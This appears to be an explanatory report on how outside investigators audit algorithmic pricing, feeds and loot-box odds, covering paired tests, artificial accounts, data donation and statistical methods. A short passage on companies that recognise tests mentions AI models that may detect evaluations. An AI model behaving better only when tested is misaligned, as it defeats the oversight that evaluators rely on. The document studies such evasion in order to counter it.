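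*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls easier to reach. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how its platform works. The findings were still preliminary in mid-November. TikTok can respond to the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's annual revenue.

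Commission officials believe their case against TikTok is the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, and the Commission accuses the company of failing to analyse them properly and to set suitable safeguards. The Commission can make that case without proving that a particular user would have been better off with a different feed, so a final decision against TikTok wouldn't by itself establish how many people the feed had harmed.

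### Why a feed is harder to audit than a price

The "same terms" baseline works fairly well for prices but is of little use for recommendation feeds. Everyone expects feeds to differ, so it is not suspicious in itself if two people's feeds have hardly a post in common. A feed also has no single number that an investigator could compare, as they could by subtracting one fare from another or checking a run of draws against a published 1 percent chance.

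The investigator has to choose something to measure, such as hostility or the share of videos about sadness, and then label large numbers of posts. Milli and colleagues had both their participants and the language model GPT-4 label posts and got similar results, but a platform can still dispute the labels. The investigator also needs a comparison feed. Twitter had a chronological feed that could serve as one, but TikTok's For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Researchers can build their own comparisons with sock-puppet accounts, which are artificial users with chosen profiles. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used such accounts. Researchers can also ask real users for copies of their own records, known as data donations.

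Platforms also don't publish terms that a feed can be checked against, like those that exposed the Korean game companies. Twitter published the weights it used to score posts, but it didn't promise anyone a particular mix. If a platform promised that videos about sadness would never exceed 5 percent of anyone's feed, an auditor could count them. Without such a promise in the TikTok case, the Commission has had to rely on the general duty to assess and reduce risks, and it has judged the company partly by reading TikTok's own risk assessments.

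## What can outside tests reveal?

The European Commission could read TikTok's own risk assessments, but journalists, academics and consumer groups usually have only outside access. They mostly rely on four methods: paired tests, artificial accounts, volunteers who shop at the same moment, and records that real users hand over.

### Paired tests and noise

A paired test compares two users or accounts that are alike in all but one respect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hotel site treats Mac users differently from Windows users:

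1. Set up two browsers that differ only in the operating system they report to the site.
2. Search for the same hotels from both at the same moment, using internet addresses in the same city.
3. Record which hotels appear, in what order and at what price.
4. Repeat with other searches over several days.

If the two browsers get different prices, the operating system may have nothing to do with it. A large site runs on several data centres that can be briefly out of step, rooms sell out between one search and the next, and the company may be running a randomized test. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, allowed for this by running one of the browsers twice. Differences between two identical Windows browsers can't come from the operating system, so they measure the noise. Only differences beyond that level are evidence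 about Macs:

excess = (differences between Mac and Windows) − (differences between the two Windows browsers)

Say the researcher checks 1,000 hotel prices. If 50 differ between Mac and Windows and 12 differ between the two Windows browsers, the operating system probably accounts for about 38 of the 50. The test can't show which 38, and in a much smaller sample the excess could be due to chance.

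Hannak and colleagues tested 16 large US shopping and travel sites in the spring of 2014, and their Expedia results show why the duplicate account matters. They searched Expedia with accounts that reported Windows 7, Windows XP, Linux and Mac, plus a second Windows 7 account as the control. The control's list of hotels had an overlap of only about 0.4 with each of the others, including the matching Windows 7 account, on a scale where 1 means the same hotels. Without that matching account, they might have concluded that Expedia singled out Windows 7 users.

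Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to one of three versions of its search results and using a cookie (a small file in the browser) to keep each visitor on the same version. An account whose cookies were deleted after every search kept moving between versions. Two of the three versions put more expensive hotels near the top of the page. Expedia confirmed that it ran extensive randomized tests.

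A researcher who uses a single duplicate account can still miss a test like this. The account that deleted its cookies got the three versions 62, 21 and 9 percent of the time, and its other results matched none of them. At those rates, two identical accounts would get the same version about 44 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09²). When that happened, the researcher would measure no noise, and a Mac account that got another version would look targeted. Using several duplicates makes this mistake less likely. The researcher can also keep the cookie and change only the reported operating system. If the results stay the same, the operating system isn't the cause.

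Even a well-controlled paired test covers only the differences the researcher thought to try. Hannak and colleagues say their method can find personalization but can't show that a site has none.

### Artificial accounts

Researchers can extend a paired test from what a browser reports to what a user has done, by creating sock-puppet accounts and giving them different pasts:

1. Create several new accounts on the same site.
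2. Have one click on expensive items and another on cheap ones, and leave two idle.
3. Run the same searches from all of them at the same time.
4. Compare the results, using the two idle accounts to measure noise.

For a week, Hannak and colleagues gave test accounts different histories on travel sites. Each night, one account reserved the most expensive hotel room and another the cheapest, at an average of $329 and $108 a night. Two more accounts clicked on such rooms without reserving them. The researchers chose reservations that required no advance payment and cancelled them afterwards. Priceline then showed hotels in a different order to the accounts that had chosen cheap rooms, but the new order had no clear link to price, and the prices themselves didn't change.

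Their simpler tests, which varied only the browser or whether the user had logged in, found clearer differences:

- Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave logged-in users a lower price on about 5 percent of hotels, by $12 on average. The sites labelled these as members' prices.
- Travelocity took about $15 off roughly 5 percent of hotels for people using an iPhone or iPad browser, with nothing on the page to tell them so.
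- Home Depot showed more expensive products to people on mobile browsers. It also charged Android users slightly more for about 6 percent of products, but only by around 41 cents.

Most of the experiments found no sign of personalization. This is only weak evidence against targeting based on a customer's past, because the experiments used a week of clicks, while a shop may have years of purchase records for a regular customer. The researchers couldn't build a purchase history at the ordinary retailers, since they would have had to buy goods and return them.

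To include real users' histories, Hannak and colleagues also paid 300 people a dollar each to run searches in their own browsers. Each search passed through the researchers' server, which immediately repeated it twice without cookies from the same internet address. The researchers used the differences between the two repeats to estimate noise, and attributed any further difference in the user's results to personalization.

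In this part of the study, the researchers found signs of personalization on nine of the 16 sites. In one case, a real user saw a hotel room at $633 while both clean searches showed it at $565. Between 2 and 12 percent of users, depending on the site, got different prices unusually often, many of them on more than one site. The researchers couldn't tell why, because real people differ in too many ways. Expedia denied varying rental-car prices between customers but could not explain the differences the researchers had found in them.

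A company can also change its rules while a study is running. On 21 April, Expedia reshuffled the test accounts among its three versions. A researcher who had given an account a new history that day could easily have mistaken the reshuffle for a response to that history.

### Volunteers who shop at the same moment

Another way to include real customers is to have many of them request the same thing at once. In September 2025, the US think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organization More Perfect Union to do this on the grocery app Instacart. They ran one test at each of five stores, two Target and three Safeway.

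Four of the tests took place on video calls and the fifth in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Organizers told the volunteers which store to select and helped them add the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. The volunteers chose pickup where they could, so that delivery wouldn't affect the price. They took screenshots, answered a survey about themselves and left without buying anything. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 provided usable data. The others had missing items, the wrong product size or the wrong store, or had trouble with the app.

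| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Items with more than one price | 74% |
| Most prices for a single item | 5 |
| Average gap between the lowest and highest price of those items | 13% |
| Largest gap | 23% |
| Average variation in the total for a basket | About 7% |

At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. A basket from the Seattle Safeway came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8 percent of shoppers got the lowest total.

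The pattern of prices at the Target in Saint Paul suggests either a randomized test or targeting. Nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every item. Mistakes or software glitches are unlikely to produce such exact matches. Shared conditions are also an unlikely cause, because everyone was looking at the same store at about the same time. Location doesn't explain the differences either, since the people in the conference room saw the same kind of differences as those on the video calls.

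Groundwork Collaborative looked for targeting by comparing prices across age, race, gender, income and how often people used Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. This is evidence against a large effect of those traits, but much weaker evidence against an effect of shopping history, because the survey recorded only whether people had used Instacart never, sometimes or often. The organizers didn't collect even that for the Safeway tests. They also had no records of what each person had bought, which Instacart would have. The study therefore proves that Instacart showed people different prices for the same groceries, but not that it targeted them.

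Instacart said it randomized by product category and location and used no personal or demographic data. It described the tests as short and limited to ten retailers. The study's results are consistent with this but couldn't confirm it. Testing with several identical new accounts would have helped, because if accounts with no history still landed in different price groups, that would have been direct evidence of random assignment.

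Instacart also said that most customers see the standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of its four prices. The screenshots don't show whether that was the standard price. If it was, the other shoppers were getting a discount, but if a lower price was standard, most shoppers were seeing a markup.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is roughly 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it got the expensive basket nearly every time. If Instacart really did assign prices at random in short tests, the high and low prices a family got would partly cancel out.

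Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the findings came out. It had offered them to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands can still test discounts and promotions on the app. Instacart had already told the researchers that brands may use data on shoppers' behavior to decide on discounts, so discounts could still be targeted.

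Simultaneous shopping works less well for prices that change by the second, as the dispute over Consumer Reports' ride-hailing test showed. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the investigation's reporter, Derek Kravitz, says that some volunteers had location services on and others off, and that only some belonged to Uber's paid membership scheme. These differences could also have contributed to a gap between two people's fares. Lyft told CBS News that its base price is "consistent across accounts". A paired test with several duplicate accounts on one phone network would check that claim better than a crowd of different people.

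### Records from real users

With data donation, researchers don't stage any requests but use records of what has already happened to people. In Britain and the EU, data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them, which makes the following design possible:

1. Users request their records, or authorize an organization to do it for them.
2. The organization removes names and other identifying details, and pools the files.
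3. Researchers work out what each column means and check it against receipts or users' own knowledge.
4. They compare how the company treated different people, or the same people before and after a change.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Uber pays its drivers. They obtained the records of 258 UK drivers through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically supplied 40 to 45 files per driver.

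Uber used to calculate UK fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which varies the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. It also stopped showing drivers the fare in their weekly reports, and it bars them from asking passengers what they paid. One driver had learned by asking that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. The files that Uber had to hand over still contained the fares.

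| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% (fixed) | 29% |
| Driver's pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and the other 21 earned more.

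Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company has said, but it began taking a larger share on expensive trips, sometimes more than half, and a smaller share on cheap ones, where it sometimes lost money. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving therefore rose from £8.47 to £11.70, although part of that rise may be inflation. Drivers earned less per minute on the trips where passengers paid the most per minute.

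Binns and colleagues also found a way to detect a rule change without seeing the rule. They trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They tested it on the following year's data and scored it by *R*², where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

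| Year of training data | Year predicted | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

The old pattern didn't predict pay at all in 2023, but the new one predicted it well a year later. Pay under dynamic pricing was therefore far from random, though drivers' experience hadn't prepared them for the new pattern.

None of this proves that Uber targeted individual drivers. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed in these years, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Some drivers suspected that the app punished them for turning down trips. Drivers whose pay held up accepted more of the trips they were offered, but the difference was small and has other possible explanations. Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company's focus was the "targeting of different trips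 to different drivers" based on their preferences and behavior. This statement is good evidence of what Uber intended, but the study doesn't measure how much a driver's history affected their pay.

Uber said it did not recognize the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that a weekly summary shows drivers how they and Uber split the fares. The rise in total earnings doesn't contradict the study's main result, because hourly pay can still fall if more people drive or they work longer hours. A fairer objection is that the 258 volunteers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. People who sign up with a campaigning organization may also have had more problems than most.

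American studies of Uber's share of fares have used several kinds of records. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that the share rose from 32 percent in 2022 to 42 percent by the end of 2024. One of his papers relies on 24,532 trips by a single driver, according to a Guardian report quoted by Slashdot. The sample is large, but it is weak evidence about other drivers' trips because it covers only one person.

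Consumer Reports instead had volunteers in Portland, Oregon, ride with drivers who had agreed to share their receipts. It calculated that Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 percent of the fares. Uber objected that the drivers had started a few feet from their riders, so they earned almost nothing for driving to the pickup, which made Uber's share look too high. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to records of ordinary trips. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory separately analyzed Oregon trip data and still put Uber's share at 44 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement is about accounting, because Uber subtracts the cost of insurance and calculates its share as around 20 percent.

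Data donation can also show what a company believes about its customers. Kravitz describes how volunteers used an Oregon law to get their profiles from the grocery chain Kroger. The profiles included guesses, many of them wrong, about their income, race and how likely they were to buy a car. A profile like this shows that the company has data it could use for targeting. To find out whether the company uses the data that way, researchers would also need records of the prices or coupons each person received.

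The company still controls what goes into the files. In February 2022, the column in Uber's records that had held the passenger's fare began to hold something else, and the commission charges disappeared. The fares returned a year later, around the time Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The change coincided with Uber's response to a court ruling on drivers' employment status, so it may have had nothing to do with hiding Uber's share of fares. But it left Binns and colleagues without figures on that share for the year just before dynamic pricing, the best year for comparison. They confirmed what the column meant before and after the gap by checking fares with drivers and passengers.

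### When a company recognizes the test

Companies can make outside tests difficult or risky. Many services forbid fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms, and researchers who break those terms may lose access or face legal action. Uber bans drivers from asking passengers about their fares, which is one of the simplest checks a driver could make. Kravitz worried that the drivers who helped Consumer Reports would lose their accounts, although he had not heard of this happening to any of them by July 2026.

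A company may also recognize a test and behave better while it lasts. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Uber used a tool called Greyball to show a fake version of its app to officials trying to investigate the company.

Artificial accounts can be easy to recognize. Those used by Hannak and colleagues ran the same 20 searches every day from neighbouring internet addresses in Boston, with nearly identical browser settings. Nothing suggests that any of the 16 sites gave them special treatment, but a site could have picked them out. Dozens of volunteers pricing the same ride in the same minute also make an unusual pattern. Uber identified Consumer Reports' volunteers afterwards, including those who had only looked at fares. Recognizing them during a test would be harder, but Uber's logs contain much of the necessary information.

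The best protection against systems that recognize tests is to use data from ordinary users. Many of the trips that Binns and colleagues studied took place years before anyone asked for the records, so Uber could not have known which ones researchers would later examine. To look good in such a study, a company would have to treat its users well all the time. It could still alter the records before handing them over, so researchers need to compare them with receipts and screenshots that users kept. Researchers can also collect the data themselves with a browser extension, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. Data from ordinary use could also help researchers evaluate AI models that may detect tests.

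Ordinary records don't include duplicate accounts or matched histories, so researchers have to find similar users and requests afterwards. This usually requires data from many more users than a controlled test does.

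## How much data separates targeting from chance?

Investigators need anywhere from a dozen to tens of thousands of observations to tell targeting from luck. They need more when the prize is rare, when the difference is small, or when they don't know in advance which users to compare.

### Testing published odds

Suppose a game publishes a 1 percent chance of a prize, but the real chance is 0.5 percent. An auditor who collects draws could accuse an honest game or clear a dishonest one. Auditors commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false accusation and a 20 percent risk of missing real cheating. Statisticians call the remaining 80 percent chance of catching it the test's *power*. The US standards agency gives a formula for the number of draws in NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

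*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the published chance and *p*₁ the real one. The bell curve gives 1.645 for the 5 percent risk and 0.842 for the 20 percent risk. If the published chance is 1 percent and the real one is 0.5 percent, the formula gives about 1,990 draws, or 2,190 with a correction that NIST also describes.

In 2,000 draws, an honest game would produce 20 prizes on average and the dishonest one 10. The auditor could accuse the company if the game produced 12 or fewer prizes. An honest game has about a 4 percent chance of producing that few, and the dishonest one about 79 percent.

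| Published odds | Real odds | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.125% (an eightfold overstatement, like Gravity's worst) | 490 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,990 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 59,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 20,100 |

A single player's bad luck is weak evidence of targeting. Someone who draws 100 times at honest odds of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of winning nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the odds were secretly cut to 0.5 percent, that chance would be 61 percent, so winning nothing is plausible either way. The probability that five such players all win nothing is 0.7 percent at honest odds (0.99⁵⁰⁰) and 8 percent at the reduced odds.

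It takes much less data to show that a company has removed a prize altogether. If the published odds of 1 percent were true, the probability of 299 draws without a win would be just under 5 percent. Reaching the same threshold would have taken 11 failures in a row for the Com2uS upgrade, with its published chance of 24 percent, and about 2,100 for Krafton's rarest component, at 0.1414 percent.

### Floor rules and averages

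These calculations assume that the odds stay the same from draw to draw. Suppose instead that a player has no chance of winning for the first 50 draws and a 2 percent chance on each later draw, and that the count restarts after a win. A player who keeps going needs 50 + 1/0.02 = 100 draws per prize on average, the same as with a constant 1 percent chance. The average could therefore look normal even over a million draws from persistent players.

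| Draws bought | Chance of at least one prize, honest 1% | Same, with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | 95% |

If half the players give up after 50 draws and the rest continue until they win, the average falls to 0.67 percent. The auditor would notice that something was wrong, but might think the company had lowered the odds of every draw.

To find the rule, the auditor has to record where each draw falls in the player's count and test early and late draws separately. If six players each buy 50 draws and win nothing, that is just enough evidence to reject a true win rate of 1 percent at the 5 percent significance level, because the chance of that result would be 4.9 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Complete records from a few players could have exposed a floor like Webzen's sooner than a very large set of unsorted draws. For a rule like KOG's, the auditor would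 also have to record what each player already owned.

### Comparing two groups of players

Now suppose that the company gives one group of players a 1.2 percent chance and another group 0.8 percent. If the groups buy equally many draws, the overall average is 1 percent, exactly as published. The auditor has to compare the groups with each other, and Select Statistics gives the formula for this in its sample-size calculator:

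*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This comes to about 9,700 draws per group. The test uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because the auditor doesn't know beforehand which group has the better odds. At roughly $1.50 per Nexon Cube, the 19,400 draws across both groups would cost about $29,000, compared with $3,000 for the 2,000 draws in the earlier test.

An auditor needs far less data when the odds are published. Without published odds, an auditor comparing two groups would need about 4,700 draws from each to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance.

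The draws also have to come from many players. If one person makes 9,700 draws and wins too rarely, that person's odds are probably low, but the draws can't show whether age or spending is the reason. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands AI systems recommend, warns of a similar problem with repeated queries to the same system: the answers are not independent, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent observations.

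### Searching through many traits

An auditor who doesn't know which trait matters may test several, such as age, location, phone and past spending. If none of 20 traits matters and the auditor tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming independent tests).

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 traits, each test would have to meet a threshold of 0.25 percent. This raises the sample needed to distinguish a rate of 1.2 percent from 0.8 percent from 9,700 to about 18,500 draws per group.

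The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the results from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong. With eight tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 1/8 of 5 percent, the next with 2/8 of 5 percent, and so on. The last result that passes counts as a finding, along with every result ranked before it. The method limits the expected share of findings that are false, so it allows a few false alarms among many real findings.

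Tests of public lotteries show how much the choice of correction can matter. *Statistical auditing and randomness test of lotto k/N-type games* (Coronel-Brizio, Hernández-Montoya and colleagues, 2008) tested four periods of a Mexican lottery and four of an Italian one. For one Italian period the *p*-value was below 0.00001, which is significant under either correction. For 211 Mexican draws it was 0.0056, just under the Bonferroni limit of 0.00625, but a simulation put it at 0.0066, just over the limit. Both Mexican figures are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, whose limit for the second-smallest result is 0.0125. The *p*-values don't show whether the draws, the records or something else caused the two anomalies.

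*Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts* (Alpay and Sarıoglu, 2026) reports a set of tests on 1,956 EuroMillions draws from 2004 to 2026, none of which gave a significant result after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Another remedy is to search for patterns in one part of the data and test the best candidates on the rest. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) used this method to check whether a language model made mistakes more often on questions with certain properties. They also shuffled the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce.

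They then simulated three audits with no real patterns. Benjamini–Hochberg gave at least one false finding in 5 to 7 percent of simulations, and the decoys did so in 10 to 23 percent. After the check on fresh data, the rates fell to about 1.5 percent for Benjamini–Hochberg and 3 to 9 percent for the decoys. Benjamini–Hochberg, the older method, was therefore safer here. The check requires more data than these audits had. With 115 to 160 questions, the decoy method confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4 percent of the time.

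### Players who report only bad luck

Suppose that 10,000 players each make 100 draws with a true 1 percent chance of winning. About 3,660 of them win nothing. If all of those players post their results on a forum to complain, but only a fifth of the others post theirs, the forum will have about 493,000 draws with 2,000 wins, an apparent win rate of 0.41 percent. More reports collected this way would only make the false result look more certain.

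The best remedy is to choose the players before they draw and collect all their results, or to obtain complete purchase records. An auditor can also treat the complaints as a tip and test it only on new draws.

If the auditor knows how likely each result was to enter the data, they can correct the imbalance by weighting the reports. In the example, counting each winner's report five times brings the estimate back to 1 percent. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds such weights into its tests. On an ordinary forum, though, nobody knows how much more likely a disappointed player is to post.

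### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look suspicious will accuse too many honest companies. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5 percent level, the risk of a false alarm is about 19 percent. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids this, but the right number depends on the size of the difference, which is unknown. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this point about privacy audits.

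A sequential test lets the auditor check after every draw. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a series of bets against the claim that the system is fair. For the game with published odds of 1 percent, it could work like this:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1, and bet that the real odds are 0.5 percent.
2. After each draw without a prize, multiply the wealth by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.
3. After each prize, multiply it by 0.005/0.01, or 0.5.
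4. Reject the published odds if the wealth reaches 20.

If the published odds are true, the bets gain nothing on average, because 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks. For a false-alarm risk of α, the threshold is 1/α.

If the real odds are 0.5 percent, this test takes about 1,940 draws on average, close to the fixed test's 1,990. It can stop after 595 draws if none of them wins a prize, but an unlucky auditor may need several thousand. The bet is also poor at detecting mild cheating, because the wealth tends to shrink when the real odds are between about 0.72 and 1 percent, even though the company has overstated them.

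Chugg and colleagues avoid relying on a single guess by adjusting the size of each bet to the earlier results. To compare two groups, they take one result from each and update the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(*a* − *b*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the two groups' results, for example 1 for a prize and 0 for none, and λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must set before seeing the results. An extension of the method covers systems that change during the audit, such as a model that a company keeps retraining.

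An auditor who watches many groups at once faces the many-traits problem again. With 20 groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 20 to 400, so wealth that grows at a constant percentage rate takes twice as long to reach it. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to pool the evidence instead. If ten independent groups each have a wealth of 1.5, none is suspicious alone, but the product is about 58, well above 20. Multiplying works best when the company treats many groups slightly unfairly. If it mistreats only one or two, losing bets on the others can cancel the evidence, so averaging the groups' wealth is safer.

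### When the price contains no luck

Unlike a loot box, whose results vary for the same player, an insurer's pricing formula normally gives the same customer the same quote each time, so asking a thousand times would yield a single observation. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that this lack of randomness causes problems for the usual statistics for comparing prices between groups.

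The standard audit fits a regression such as

price = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × risk + *r*

where *b* is the price gap between groups at equal risk and *r* is whatever the equation fails to explain. The usual formula for the uncertainty in *b* treats *r* as random noise, equally large everywhere. With a fixed price formula, *r* contains no noise. It is the part of the insurer's formula that a straight line misses, and it may be much larger in some neighbourhoods than in others.

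Huang and Hooker recommend an existing correction called HC3. If *X* is the table of data on all the customers and *x*ᵢ is customer *i*'s row, written as a column, the two formulas for the variance are

usual: σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

HC3: (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ [Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ *r*ᵢ² / (1 − *h*ᵢ)²] (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

The usual formula applies one average error, σ², to every customer. HC3 uses each customer's own error, *r*ᵢ, and enlarges it according to how unusual that customer's data are, as measured by *h*ᵢ.

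They applied this to quotes that the news organization ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois car insurers. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, in 923 zip codes. The corrected standard errors, which measure the uncertainty, ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so an auditor couldn't have known without calculating them whether the usual figure was too large or too small.

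At every insurer, the driver would pay more in majority-non-white zip codes than in majority-white ones with comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. The gap was large enough for the usual method to find too, so the correction here changed the precision but not the conclusion.

It made far more difference to a test for proxies, which asks whether a variable such as neighbourhood risk partly stands in for race. The auditor fits the regression without race, adds race, and sees how much the coefficient on risk moves. Standard practice treats the two coefficients as independent and adds their variances. But both come from the same prices, so much of their error is shared and cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

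Var(*c* − *c*′) = Var(*c*) + Var(*c*′) − 2 Cov(*c*, *c*′)

Including the last term reduced the standard error by 92 percent on average. The number of insurers with a statistically significant shift rose from zero to all 34. For 16 of them, the coefficient also moved by more than 10 percent, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for flagging a company.

That minimum is a judgment call, and the number of insurers flagged depends heavily on it. With a 12 percent minimum, only six would be flagged. The regression also controlled only for average claims in the area and whether the zip code was in Chicago. The insurance industry objects that average claims don't represent each insurer's own risks. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

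An ordinary test that finds no difference doesn't clear a company, because the sample may have been too small. An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the company, which passes only if the data show that the gap is within a tolerance. If the range of plausible gaps lies partly inside and partly outside the tolerance, the result is "insufficient information". Huang and Hooker set the tolerance at 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51, and all 34 insurers failed.

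### Traits or a lottery?

A reliable difference between users can still come from a randomized test. To tell whether it depends on traits, researchers can hold a lottery of their own. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, recommend a permutation test:

1. Assign each of several matching artificial accounts a profile by lot, such as a history of expensive or cheap purchases.
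2. Measure the gap between the two profiles when all the accounts make the same request at once.
3. Shuffle the profile labels among the accounts in every possible way, and count how often the gap is at least as large.

Suppose that four accounts have an expensive history and four have a cheap one. If all four with the expensive history see $12 and the others see $10, only one of the 70 ways to assign the histories to the accounts puts every $12 price in the expensive group. A price lottery that ignored the histories would produce this pattern at most 1.4 percent of the time. But if three accounts with the expensive history and one with the cheap history see $12, 17 of the 70 assignments (24 percent) put at least three of the $12 prices in the expensive group, so the result is no reason to suspect targeting.

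The permutation test works even if the accounts affect one another, while many standard tests assume they don't. Tschantz and colleagues found that browsers do affect one another's Google ads. In each of four experiments, browsers running alone saw a wider variety of ads than browsers running alongside seven others.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta used the method on a larger scale in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014). They could run only ten browsers at once, so they ran many batches and shuffled labels only within each batch. This kept changes in the ads over time from looking like an effect of the profile. Searching for many patterns can turn one up by chance, so they trained a program to tell the groups apart using one part of the data and tested it on the rest.

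In all four experiments, browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse got different ads, including ads for a rehabilitation centre. Browsers set to "male" saw more ads for a coaching service that promised high salaries, but only one of the five gender experiments found a significant difference. The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore much stronger for substance abuse than for gender. The repeats took place two months later, though, and the advertisers may have changed their campaigns by then.

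A system can also combine targeting with chance by using traits to set the probabilities in its lottery, as a contextual bandit does. If one profile has a 60 percent chance of the higher price and the other has 40 percent, researchers need about 95 accounts per profile to detect the difference. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, they need about 390 per profile. By the same formula, if a trait had split the 193 Instacart volunteers evenly, researchers would probably have detected a 20-point difference but would have had only about a 29 percent chance of detecting a 10-point one.

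Researchers can't randomly assign traits to real customers. They can shuffle the trait labels among customers who made the same request at the same place and time, but a significant result could still come from something correlated with the trait, such as a newer phone. To find out which one matters, they have to use artificial accounts and change one thing at a time.

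## Can an operator prove that everyone gets the same odds?

An operator has the code that sets its odds, so it doesn't have to estimate them from thousands of draws. Gambling regulators have long made operators show this code to independent laboratories. Cryptography can also let players check a draw themselves, or let an operator prove facts about a secret rule without revealing it.

### What gambling rules forbid

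Britain bans online games of chance from adjusting the likelihood of winning according to earlier payouts or takings. The ban is in the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), which uses the term "compensated" for such games.

An operator could cheat either in generating the random numbers or in turning them into results, so the Commission has rules for both:

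- The numbers must be unpredictable, and the results must match the game's theoretical odds.
- The game has to use the numbers in the order it receives them, and can't throw one away to adapt the result.
- The operator can't change the odds while people are able to play. It has to take the game offline first and then post a notice such as "new odds". Terms that let it change the rules at any time are not acceptable.
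- A free demonstration version has to represent the odds of the paid game accurately.

Suppose a game has a 1 percent chance of a prize, but whenever the first random number would win, the game discards it and uses the next one. The player has to win twice in a row, so the real chance is 0.01 percent. The generator works correctly, so a laboratory that tested only the generator would miss the cheating.

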